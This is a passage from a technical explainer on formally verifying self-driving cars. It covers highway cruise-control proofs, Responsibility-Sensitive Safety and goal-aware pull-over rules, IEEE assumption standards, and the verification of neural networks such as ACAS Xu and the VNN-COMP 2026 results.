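x₁ + v₁²/(2b) < x₂ + v₂²/(2B) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2b) < x₃ + v₃²/(2B).

The middle step holds because b is no greater than B. So car 1 is also safely behind car 3, and one can repeat the argument to show that each car is safely behind every car ahead of it.

This removes both dangers. Delays don't accumulate, because each car keeps enough room to absorb its own full delay whatever happens further ahead. The car in the middle isn't trapped either, because it has room to stop and the car behind it must also keep enough room.

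### Cars that enter and leave the lane

In a model of a single lane, a lane change is a car appearing or disappearing. The third model therefore gives each car an existence bit, which is 1 while the car is in the lane and 0 otherwise. In each round of the loop, any number of cars may first disappear or appear, and then the cars drive as before. A car may leave at any time, but it may enter only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it.

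The proof has to show that leaving, entering and driving each keep every car safely behind all the cars ahead. The previous theorem covers driving. When a car leaves, the car behind it gets a new leader that it was already safely behind. When a car enters, it is safely behind its new leader, and so safely behind every car further ahead. By the same reasoning, the cars behind it are safely behind it.

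At 30 m/s, a car needs more than 33.75 metres both in front and behind to enter a lane. The gap between the two cars already there must therefore exceed 67.5 metres plus the length of the entering car. The car behind may still have less than the 55.1 metres it needs to pass its own test, in which case it must brake at its next decision.

### Simultaneous lane changes

With several lanes, manoeuvres that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one car is about to merge into the middle lane just ahead of car M, and another just behind M. A natural way to make room for a merging car is to have the car behind it slow down and the car in front of it speed up. This works for either merge alone, but if both happen at once, M would have to simultaneously slow down for the car merging ahead and speed up for the car merging behind.

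Loos and colleagues rule out this situation by letting a car enter only a space that is already large enough, so M never receives a request to make room. The cars merging ahead of and behind M must each enter at a safe distance from it. A car must wait if its space is too small.

Two cars might also aim for the same space from opposite sides. The model handles lane entries one at a time, even when they happen at the same instant, so the second car must pass the test against the first. Real cars would need a way to agree on this order. Otherwise both could check the space at the same moment, find it empty and move in.

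The highway model gives each car a separate existence bit for each lane. A car crossing a line exists in both lanes until it has completely left the old one. Lanes affect each other only when cars appear or disappear, so the one-lane theorem applies to every lane. The final theorem is that if every car starts safely behind the car ahead in its lane, no cars on the highway ever collide.

This last step depends on the lanes' controllers being independent. Their independence is least obvious for a car astride two lanes, which has only one acceleration but must keep a safe distance in both. The published proof doesn't discuss this case separately. A real car would have to follow the stricter of the two tests.

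### Changing the controller

Only the two-car theorem refers to the details of the controller and the equations of motion. A manufacturer with a different cruise control has to prove it safe for two cars, and the results for lanes and highways then carry over.

As a contract, the two-car theorem assumes that the car ahead moves forwards and brakes no harder than B, and guarantees that the follower stays safely behind. The assumption is about the lead car's brakes and doesn't depend on how well its controller behaves, so the cars' contracts avoid the circular dependence that arises when speed control and steering rely on each other's guarantees.

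A new controller must still preserve the same relation and use only the position and speed of the car ahead. A controller for tightly spaced convoys might break the second requirement by also using the accelerations that other cars' controllers are choosing at the same moment. The proof would then have to account for those cars, and somebody would have to redo the argument for the lane.

Prebet and colleagues replaced the controller in this way for two cars. They proved that the new controller refines the old one, which means that it can only bring the system into states that the old one could also reach. Any safety theorem about the old controller therefore holds for the new one. The new controller takes its commands from a neural network, subject to the same distance checks. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) also uses the 2011 two-car model,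 as a scenario for a software agent that controls a car's distance and lane changes.

### The parts a computer checked

KeYmaera could not handle an unlimited number of cars, so it checked only the two-car theorem. In *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, Renshaw, Loos and Platzer describe the steps from two cars to a highway as a formal proof done entirely by hand. They built a new prover, KeYmaeraD, and used it to verify a single lane that cars can enter and leave. A script of about 400 lines guides the proof, which has 1,134 nodes and took 40 seconds on a laptop.

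They simplified the model to do this, by assuming that each car knows the position and speed of every other car in the lane and that all cars brake at the same rate. Their proof also covers only one lane, so the highway theorem still has only a pen-and-paper proof.

Their work also shows how mistakes get into proofs. Their first invariant did not require each car to be behind its leader. They proved it, then realised that it did not obviously imply the safety they wanted, and added the requirement. The paper also printed the proof rule for loops in an unsound form, which they later corrected in an erratum. KeYmaeraD used the correct rule, so the theorem was unaffected.

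### Assumptions and mixed traffic

Some press reports exaggerated the highway result, as the research group acknowledges on its own page, Symbolaris' *Case Study*. The theorem is about a model, although the title of the university's press release, *Carnegie Mellon Methods Keep Bugs Out Of Software For Self-Driving Cars* (2011), refers to software. In *Safe Intersections*, Loos and Platzer (2011) list the simplifications they made for traffic proofs of this kind, including straight lanes, accurate sensing, a bounded delay and instant changes of acceleration. The table shows how well the main assumptions hold when verified cars share the road with human drivers.

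| Assumption | In mixed traffic |
|---|---|
| Lanes are straight | Fails on every curve, whoever is driving |
| Accurate updates arrive within ε | Fails if a car depends on radio messages that others do not send. A car's own sensors may meet it, within their error |
| Each car identifies the car ahead correctly | Harder, because human-driven cars may not broadcast their position and lane |
| Every car can brake at b, and none brakes harder than B | Fails on ice, with worn brakes, or if the car ahead crashes |
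| Every car follows the rule | Fails |

The last assumption is stronger than a single car needs to avoid hitting the car ahead. The two-car theorem assumes only that the leader stays within the limits of its brakes and engine, so a verified car can stay safely behind a human driver. But it has no protection from a human driver who follows it too closely or cuts in. If a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the relation no longer holds, and the theorem gives no guarantee from then on.

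Crashes further ahead cause a similar problem. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, a follower 55.1 metres behind that starts braking at 5 m/s² half a second later will hit the wreck at about 22 m/s. The highway model can exclude this case only because every car in it follows the rule, so none crashes.

Even the assumption that a braking car slows down can fail. Prebet and colleagues found this in the default settings of their case study's simulator, where the "brake" command only lowered the car's target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. The safety theorem applied to the written specification but not to the simulator, so they had to train a new network with a different setting.

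Writing down the assumptions can also help engineers decide where a car should be allowed to drive. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) used KeYmaera X to prove that several designs for an in-lane driving feature were safe. They refined the feature's requirements and defined its operational design domain based on the assumptions needed for the proofs. For the highway proof, this could mean excluding roads so slippery that a car can't brake at b.

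### What the verified distances cost

Larger gaps mean fewer cars on the road. If cars 4.5 metres long keep 55.1 metres apart at 30 m/s, each lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour, or roughly one every two seconds.

Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, studied efficiency for cars that exchange their positions and speeds by radio. They call the 2011 assumption of a bounded delay infeasible for wireless communication, because no message is certain to arrive. Their controller therefore returns control to the driver if it receives no message within a set timeout. Until then, it uses the greatest acceleration that is safe to hold for the whole timeout. They proved in KeYmaera, with 334 manual interactions, that this is safe for two cars. They showed separately that any greater acceleration could lead to a collision.

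With a longer timeout, the driver has to take over less often, but the car must be more cautious, because the leader could have been braking ever since its last message. To find the best compromise, the researchers measured how much of the range from full braking to full acceleration the car could safely use. They averaged this share over gaps of up to 200 metres and speeds of 45 to 75 miles per hour, and counted it as zero whenever the driver had to take over. The cars could accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 10 m/s², and they sent ten messages a second. In the radio model, about 96% of messages get through at 50 metres, 42% at 100 metres and almost none at 200.

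The best timeout was 3.2 seconds, with an efficiency of 0.709. A car that never lost contact and could always hold its speed, but never accelerate, would score 10/12, or 0.83. The score gives equal weight to every combination of gap and speed from which a crash is still avoidable, including very small gaps that a well-controlled car would rarely be in, so it does not measure traffic flow.

The controller's formula allows a rough estimate of traffic flow. A car following another at the same speed can hold that speed only if the gap is at least the speed multiplied by the timeout. At 30 m/s with a timeout of 3.2 seconds, the minimum gap is 96 metres, which allows roughly 1,070 cars an hour in each lane. A timeout of one second would reduce the gap to 30 metres and allow about 3,100 cars an hour, but drivers would have to take over more often.

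Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume both cars brake equally hard. If the follower could count on braking at only 5 m/s² while the leader might brake at 10 m/s², every gap would have to be 45 metres longer. Loos and colleagues suggest adjusting the timeout to the distance between the cars, since messages are much more likely to arrive at short range.

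## Proving manoeuvres that take several steps

The highway proof shows that a car can avoid hitting the one ahead, but not that it can get where it needs to go. A self-driving car that develops a fault may have to cross two lanes and stop at a particular place on the shoulder, and each step must leave the car able to take the next. The proofs in this section build on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017.

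### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) rules out absolute safety because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another car from driving into it. The paper aims instead for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This goal is the paper's mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

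They also give further reasons not to rely on test driving or simulation. Any change to the planning software would restart the count of test miles. A simulator that is accurate for one version may be wrong for the next, because the new version might confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

RSS therefore replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check now. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) describes an RSS rule as a pair (A, α), where A is the condition and α is a control strategy called the proper response. If A holds when the car begins the response, and other road users stay within stated limits, the car will not collide with anyone during the response.

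The rules are based on five informal principles. A car should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It should not insist on its right of way, and it should be careful where it can't see far. It should avoid any crash it can without causing another.

The best-known rule is for following another car in a lane. The gap must be greater than

d = max(0, v_rear ρ + a_max ρ²/2 + (v_rear + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_front²/(2b_max)).

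ρ is the rear car's response time, a_max is its maximum acceleration, b_min is the hardest it can brake comfortably, and b_max is the hardest the front car can brake in an emergency. When the gap is about to shrink to d, the proper response is for the rear car to brake at b_min.

Where d is positive, this is the acceleration test from the 2011 highway proof in different notation. If we write ε for ρ, A for a_max, b for b_min and B for b_max, and expand the squared term as in that proof, the formula becomes

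d = v_rear²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_rear) − v_front²/(2B),

which is the gap that a car in the highway proof needs before it may accelerate. For two cars at 30 m/s with the earlier parameters, both give 55.1 metres.

If the front car is much faster, the expression is negative. For a rear car at 10 m/s and a front car at 30 m/s, it is about −39 metres. RSS then sets d to zero, so the rear car only has to be behind the front one. That requirement is a separate condition in the highway proof.

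The symbols also differ slightly in meaning. In the highway proof, b is the braking that every car can achieve, whereas in RSS it is a braking limit set for comfort. The RSS value is usually smaller, so the required gap is longer.

According to Haydon and colleagues, the main idea of RSS is to split the claim "there will be no collisions" into a lemma that no vehicles collide if they all follow the rules, and an assumption that they all do. Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof, and that proof doesn't have to describe how vehicles make their decisions, so they may contain neural networks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the prover KeYmaera X to prove that, in a model whose controller follows RSS, no choice the rules permit leads to a collision.

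The lemma can also help to establish legal fault when two cars collide. At least one of them must have broken a rule, provided the assumed physical values held. Two cars that both follow the rules can still collide if the road is too icy for the rear one to brake at b_min.

### A logic for reaching a goal

Ichiro Hasuo and his co-authors extended RSS so that a rule also guarantees that the car reaches a goal. They call the result goal-aware RSS. Its proofs use differential Floyd–Hoare logic, which adds equations of motion to a classic logic for reasoning about computer programs. Each statement in this logic has four parts:

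{A} α {B} : S

- **A, the precondition,** holds at the start.
- **α, the program,** describes what the car does and how it moves.
- **B, the postcondition,** holds when the program ends.
- **S, the safety condition,** holds at every moment from start to finish.

The classic logic has no S, because users of ordinary software mostly care about its final output. Without S, a statement about a car could be true even if the car crashed on the way, as long as it ended up in the right place.

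The four-part statement also requires the program to end. If the postcondition puts the car on the shoulder, a car that waits in its lane forever doesn't satisfy the statement. By contrast, the earlier wall theorem is true of a car that never moves, and the highway theorem is true if all the cars are stationary.

One can prove that a phase of motion ends by finding a quantity that stays positive during the phase and falls at no less than a fixed positive rate. Without that minimum rate, the quantity might fall more and more slowly and never reach zero.

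The rule for following another car fits this form. A is that the gap is greater than d. The program α is the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates for ρ seconds and then brakes at b_min. B is that both cars have stopped, and S is that the rear car is behind the front one. During the response time, the invariant is that the gap exceeds d calculated with the remaining response time instead of the full ρ.

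Statements can be combined in sequence, as contracts can. If {A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S are true, then so is {A} α; β {C} : S. A long manoeuvre is therefore safe if each step is safe and ends in a state from which the next step may begin.

### Pulling over, worked out backwards

The main example is an emergency stop on a motorway. The car is in lane 1 behind another car and must stop at a position T on the shoulder, which is lane 3. Two more cars are driving in lane 2. Hasuo and his co-authors allow three seconds for each lane change, during which the car counts as being in both lanes and must keep the RSS distance from the car ahead in each. This rule covers a car astride two lanes, a case the highway proof didn't discuss separately.

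They divide the manoeuvre into four subgoals:

1. Get into a position in lane 1 from which it is safe to change lanes.
2. Be in lane 2.
3. Be on the shoulder.
4. Stand still at T.

They then find a response for each subgoal and work out the preconditions from the last step to the first. This order is necessary because each step has to establish the next step's precondition.

**Stopping at T.** Let p be the car's position, v its speed and b its comfortable braking rate. The car holds its speed until its braking distance equals the distance left, and then brakes at b. The precondition is that the car is on the shoulder, moving, and

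v²/(2b) ≤ T − p.

This is the invariant from the wall example, with T in place of the wall. While the car holds its speed, the spare distance T − p − v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate v, so it reaches zero in finite time. The car then brakes, which keeps the spare distance at zero while v falls at the rate b. When v reaches zero, T − p is also zero, so the car stops exactly at T.

**Moving onto the shoulder.** This step must end with the car on the shoulder and still able to stop at T. The response is to hold the car's speed during the lane change and brake only when the stopping distance requires it. The car begins no faster than the car ahead and never accelerates, so a gap that is safe at the start remains safe. The main condition is again v²/(2b) ≤ T − p.

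Satisfying that inequality doesn't guarantee enough time to change lanes. If b is 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s satisfies it 10 metres before T, but would then stop after two seconds, partway through a three-second lane change.

**Moving into lane 2.** The response is the same, but while the car straddles lanes 1 and 2 it also has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead in lane 1. The two lane changes together take six seconds. At 20 m/s, braking at b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres and four seconds to stop, so it must first hold its speed for two seconds, covering another 40 metres. If it follows these responses, it has to start leaving lane 1 at least 80 metres before T, twice its stopping distance.

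**Getting into position** is the hardest step, because the car can merge either between the two cars in lane 2 or behind both. To merge between them, it needs a safe gap in front and behind and must match the speed of the car in front. One of the four responses for this is to accelerate to the speed limit, hold that speed, and then brake to match the car in front. The car times its braking to end up exactly the safe distance ahead of the car behind.

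The precondition for this response must guarantee a safe distance from the car in front on arrival, a safe distance from the car ahead in lane 1 throughout, and enough room to stop at T. These requirements conflict because accelerating makes room behind the merging car but leaves less road before T. To merge behind both cars, it brakes to the lowest permitted speed and, if necessary, holds that speed until the gap is large enough.

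The finished program checks which preconditions hold and runs the corresponding sequence of responses. Its overall precondition joins the separate ones with "or", so adding another response can only increase the number of situations it covers. This overall precondition contains dozens of inequalities, so it is hard for people to read, but a computer can easily check it while the vehicle is moving.

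The proof assumes that the other cars hold a constant speed. If one changes speed, the car may fail to reach T, but it can still avoid a collision because the RSS distance already allows for hard braking by the car ahead. The researchers expect a separate layer that only avoids collisions to take over in such cases.

The researchers applied the rules of the logic by hand and used the algebra software Mathematica only to solve the equations and check that one condition implied another. They estimate that an expert needs several days to derive a rule of this complexity. They also derived another for a road with four lanes and two possible stopping places, where the car can't tell whether the nearer place is occupied until it gets close.

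This effort matters because every driving scenario needs its own rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) argues against deriving so many rules with pen and paper because the results would be hard to maintain and account for.

### Testing the pull-over rule in simulation

Hasuo and his co-authors tested the rule with a prototype path planner from the carmaker Mazda. At each time step, the planner generates many short paths and picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines safety, progress, comfort, traffic law and what the vehicle can physically do. They compared three versions:

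- the planner alone
- the planner with a monitor and fallback that enforced the ordinary RSS rule for following other cars
- the planner with a monitor and fallback that enforced the goal-aware rule

They examined whether the car avoided collisions and reached T, and whether the conditions were practical to check while driving. They also compared the versions on journey time, comfort and how often the monitor interrupted the planner. With the goal-aware rule, the car reached its goal safely. The ordinary rule didn't ensure this, because it could let the car drive as far as T without leaving lane 1.

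For example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s in lane 1, with nothing in front of it and another car beside it in lane 2 going at the same speed. The ordinary rule never requires the car to brake, but it can't change lanes because the other car is in the way. To merge behind that car, it could slow to 15 m/s and drop back 8.35 metres, the RSS distance at those speeds with the earlier parameters. This takes about 35 metres of road, and the two lane changes and the stop take another 67.5. The car must therefore begin to slow down about 103 metres before T, when it is in no danger of hitting anything. A goal-aware rule makes it do so. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same scenario and also treats collision avoidance as necessary but not sufficient.

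The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because the fallback was the same Mazda planner with a different cost function, not the verified program. The new cost function favoured the path closest to the proper response, and the theorem doesn't cover the difference between that path and the response.

### Turning across oncoming traffic

Using an RSS rule outside its intended scenario can be dangerous. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that the autopilot in the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at an intersection even with a library of RSS rules safeguarding it. The rule in use was essentially the one for following another car in a lane, which does not cover cars whose paths cross.

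Haydon and colleagues derived a rule for a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car, in a country where people drive on the left. Intersections are hard to model because the cars respond to each other. If each car had five phases, such as approaching, waiting and turning, the pair could be in 25 combinations, and someone listing them by hand could easily miss one.

Their method lets the modeller describe each car separately, as a graph. Each node stands for a phase and contains equations of motion, and each arrow out of it carries a condition. The car follows the equations until one of the conditions becomes true, then immediately moves to the next phase. The method then combines the graphs into a single program.

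A person still has to choose the proper response, but an algorithm works out the condition under which that response is safe. For the pull-over, people had to find those conditions themselves. Haydon and colleagues proved that the rule for turning was safe, and in experiments they found it both safe and not overly cautious.

Earlier studies of intersections used model checking. Haydon and colleagues note that one relied on random sampling, so its guarantee was not absolute, and that another left out continuous motion.

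### Disputes over the assumptions

Critics of RSS mainly object that people choose its parameters, that other drivers won't keep to its assumptions, and that it makes cars too cautious.

The proofs hold for all positive parameter values, as long as b_min is no greater than b_max, so they can't show which values to use. The choice greatly affects the required gap. In the example at 30 m/s, lowering b_min from 5 to 3 m/s² increases the gap from 55 metres to 119. Keeping b_min at 5 but assuming that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², instead of 8, reduces it to 36. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

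Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that the values need outside approval, and they want manufacturers to settle them with regulators early. Data can help set the values, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites a study that calibrated the model on recordings of everyday driving. But even if recordings show how often drivers brake at 8 m/s², someone still has to decide how rare such braking must be before a car may ignore it.

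The objection is correct, but it applies to every self-driving car, because any following distance implies some assumption about braking. In RSS, the assumption is at least an explicit number that a regulator can reject.

The objection about other drivers is more serious. Haydon and colleagues reply that assuming compliance is realistic, because a monitor can enforce the rules in automated vehicles, and law and custom already enforce the mild rules for other road users, such as pedestrians not jumping onto a highway. This is convincing for the rule about following another car, which mainly requires the front car not to brake harder than b_max, but less so at an intersection, where people do speed and a turning car must assume how fast an oncoming driver will approach.

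Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead promise only that a car following RSS won't cause an accident. This claim is much easier to defend but less valuable to passengers, who also want to avoid accidents caused by others. They also promise that the car will compensate for others' reasonable mistakes, which covers part of the difference, but they leave open which mistakes count as reasonable.

The distance formula could make cars too cautious because it assumes that the car ahead could brake as hard as possible at the worst moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid very defensive driving, which they expected to confuse human drivers and block traffic. Other researchers have since tried to make RSS less restrictive. Haydon and colleagues mention methods for choosing parameters that balance safety against progress, and a version that lets cars swerve as well as brake. Researchers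 can also make goal-aware rules more permissive by adding responses, without losing the proofs. However, the finding that the intersection rule is not overly cautious comes from its developers and covers only one manoeuvre.

### The IEEE standard on assumptions

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers of automated vehicles must consider when they build safety models. The assumptions cover the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The standard applies to safety models in general, so a manufacturer can follow it without using RSS. An IEEE white paper describes how several formal models use these assumptions.

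In April 2025, IEEE published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, that explains step by step how to apply the IEEE 2846 standard (IEEE, 2025). It covers how to decide which assumptions apply in a given scenario, update them as the scenario develops, and find suitable values for them. In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) also announced an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and IEEE planned to issue the final version that summer.

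The working group's eight voting members at that time were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not a voting member. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation sometimes attended as observers.

IEEE 3321 gives manufacturers and regulators a common list of assumptions to discuss, but the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, warns that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

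## What can be proved about a neural network on its own

The RSS proofs take the distances and speeds of other vehicles as given. In a real car, neural networks often estimate these quantities from camera images. Engineers therefore want guarantees about the networks themselves.

### The verification query

Most tools for verifying networks answer the same question. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write it as

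∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

A verification tool takes a network N, a description P of a region of inputs, and a description Q of the outputs that violate the requirement. It checks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. If one does, the tool returns it as a counterexample. If none does, the network meets the requirement throughout the region, including on inputs that nobody has tested.

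Suppose a network takes a car's speed and its distance from a wall and outputs an acceleration. P could be "the speed is at least 20 m/s and the distance is at most 40 metres", and Q could be "the acceleration is positive". Showing that no input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q would prove that the network never makes the car speed up under those conditions.

Networks most often apply the ReLU function to their weighted sums. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without such functions, a network would be linear, and linear programming could quickly find its largest output over a region with straight edges.

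Each ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear. A tool could in principle solve one linear program for each combination of on and off ReLUs, so verifying a ReLU network against linear requirements always terminates, unlike verifying hybrid systems in general. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

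### A network with two inputs

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The requirement is y ≤ 1. It holds because y is the absolute difference between the two inputs, but a tool has to prove this from the weights.

The simplest method is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each value, layer by layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. The method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although their outputs can never both be positive.

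Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all inputs, so y ≤ 1.

Linear relaxation can often avoid the split by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so

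y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the relationship between the two ReLUs. More generally, if z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, and a tool can adjust α to get the best bound.

Relaxation isn't always enough. The network also satisfies y ≤ x₁ + x₂, but when both inputs are 0, the relaxation allows y to be as large as 1. The real output there is 0, so this violation is a false alarm. Splitting into cases again proves the bound, because y − (x₁ + x₂) is −2x₂ in one case and −2x₁ in the other, and neither can be positive.

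Branch and bound combines these methods. The tool first tries to prove the requirement with relaxed bounds, and usually also searches for a counterexample. If neither succeeds, it splits the problem in two, by fixing one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other, or by halving the range of an input. It then repeats the process on each part. Fixing more ReLUs tightens the bounds. The tool stops when it has proved the requirement for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

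The difficulty of verification depends heavily on the size of the input region. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so the network is y = x₁ − x₂ and the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. Even a large network can be easy to verify if the inputs vary so little that few of its ReLUs can switch.

### NP-completeness

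Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

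One can turn a 3-SAT problem into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The sum of these units is zero exactly when every clause is true. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a. This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A tool that could quickly answer every query about networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and no known algorithm can do that.

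NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 cases in which a network encodes a random 3-SAT problem with up to 100 variables.

### The ACAS Xu networks

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming to handle ReLUs. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks to issue turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the relative position, heading and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory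 with the lowest score.

The researchers wrote ten properties. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An aviation engineer would want this kind of requirement, and it can be stated because the inputs are physical quantities. Verification took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished.

These networks are now a standard test. Ladner and colleagues describe 186 queries, which check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the best tool needed about two seconds for many of them. Graphics processors account for some of the improvement, but a tool that ran without one solved 183.

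The property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. Each failure comes with a specific encounter between two aircraft in which the network's output violates the property.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP began in 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and specifications became larger and more complex each year up to 2022. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. Entrants earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

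The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 queries (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to optimising the relaxation, and the β to a method for including the splits when it calculates bounds.

Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. A deliberately simple tool solved 1,551 by searching for counterexamples and calculating relaxed bounds, without ever splitting a problem. Basic methods were therefore enough for almost half the queries.

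The table shows the winner's results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What can vary | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
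| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All pixels, slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | All pixels, slightly | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | All pixels, by five different amounts | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every query about a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 unsolved for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain functions more complicated than ReLUs, and the researchers who proposed the transformer benchmark had already removed the easy queries. They removed easy queries from CIFAR-100 too, so these scores don't measure how often verification would succeed on randomly chosen pictures.

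Some of the tools' answers were wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a result that none exists is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times.

Wrong proofs can also go unnoticed. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with the winner's 123. Few if any of those queries have known counterexamples, so the results can't show whether ACT is better at this task or wrong. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

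Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. On an extended-track benchmark named after adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 of the 50 queries, while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17, so at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when the counterexample violates the property only within a small numerical tolerance.

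### Local robustness and recognising a pedestrian

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, which means that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it for an input x and a limit ε:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

Here f(x) is the network's answer for x. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is usually the largest change to any colour value in the picture, so an ε of 1/255 allows each value to change by up to one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

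According to Alberti and colleagues, researchers focus on local robustness because it applies even to image classifiers, which usually lack a full specification. It also involves only small regions of inputs, which are easier for verification tools to handle because fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within them.

Robustness is worth checking because an accurate network can still be fragile. Two of the three traffic-sign networks in the competition recognise more than 95% of German test signs. Yet the winning tool found small changes to the image that led to a wrong answer in 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved robustness in any query.

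However, proving local robustness does very little to show that a car will recognise a pedestrian. The definition requires only that the network's answers match each other, so a network that labels every picture "empty road" is perfectly robust. Even when the network labels the original picture correctly, the proof covers only pictures almost identical to it, so it doesn't cover the same pedestrian a step further on or another pedestrian in a dark coat.

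The MetaRoom benchmark shows how small these regions can be. Its regions describe camera movements instead of arbitrary changes to pixels, but some extend only a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, a distance a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond. Covering one metre of forward movement in a single unchanging scene would take 50,000 regions of this size.

The benchmark closest to detecting pedestrians uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. At least one box must still identify the same object after any small change to the picture. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 queries, but the pictures are only 52 by 52 pixels, and the simplified version replaces the main part of YOLO with a much smaller network.

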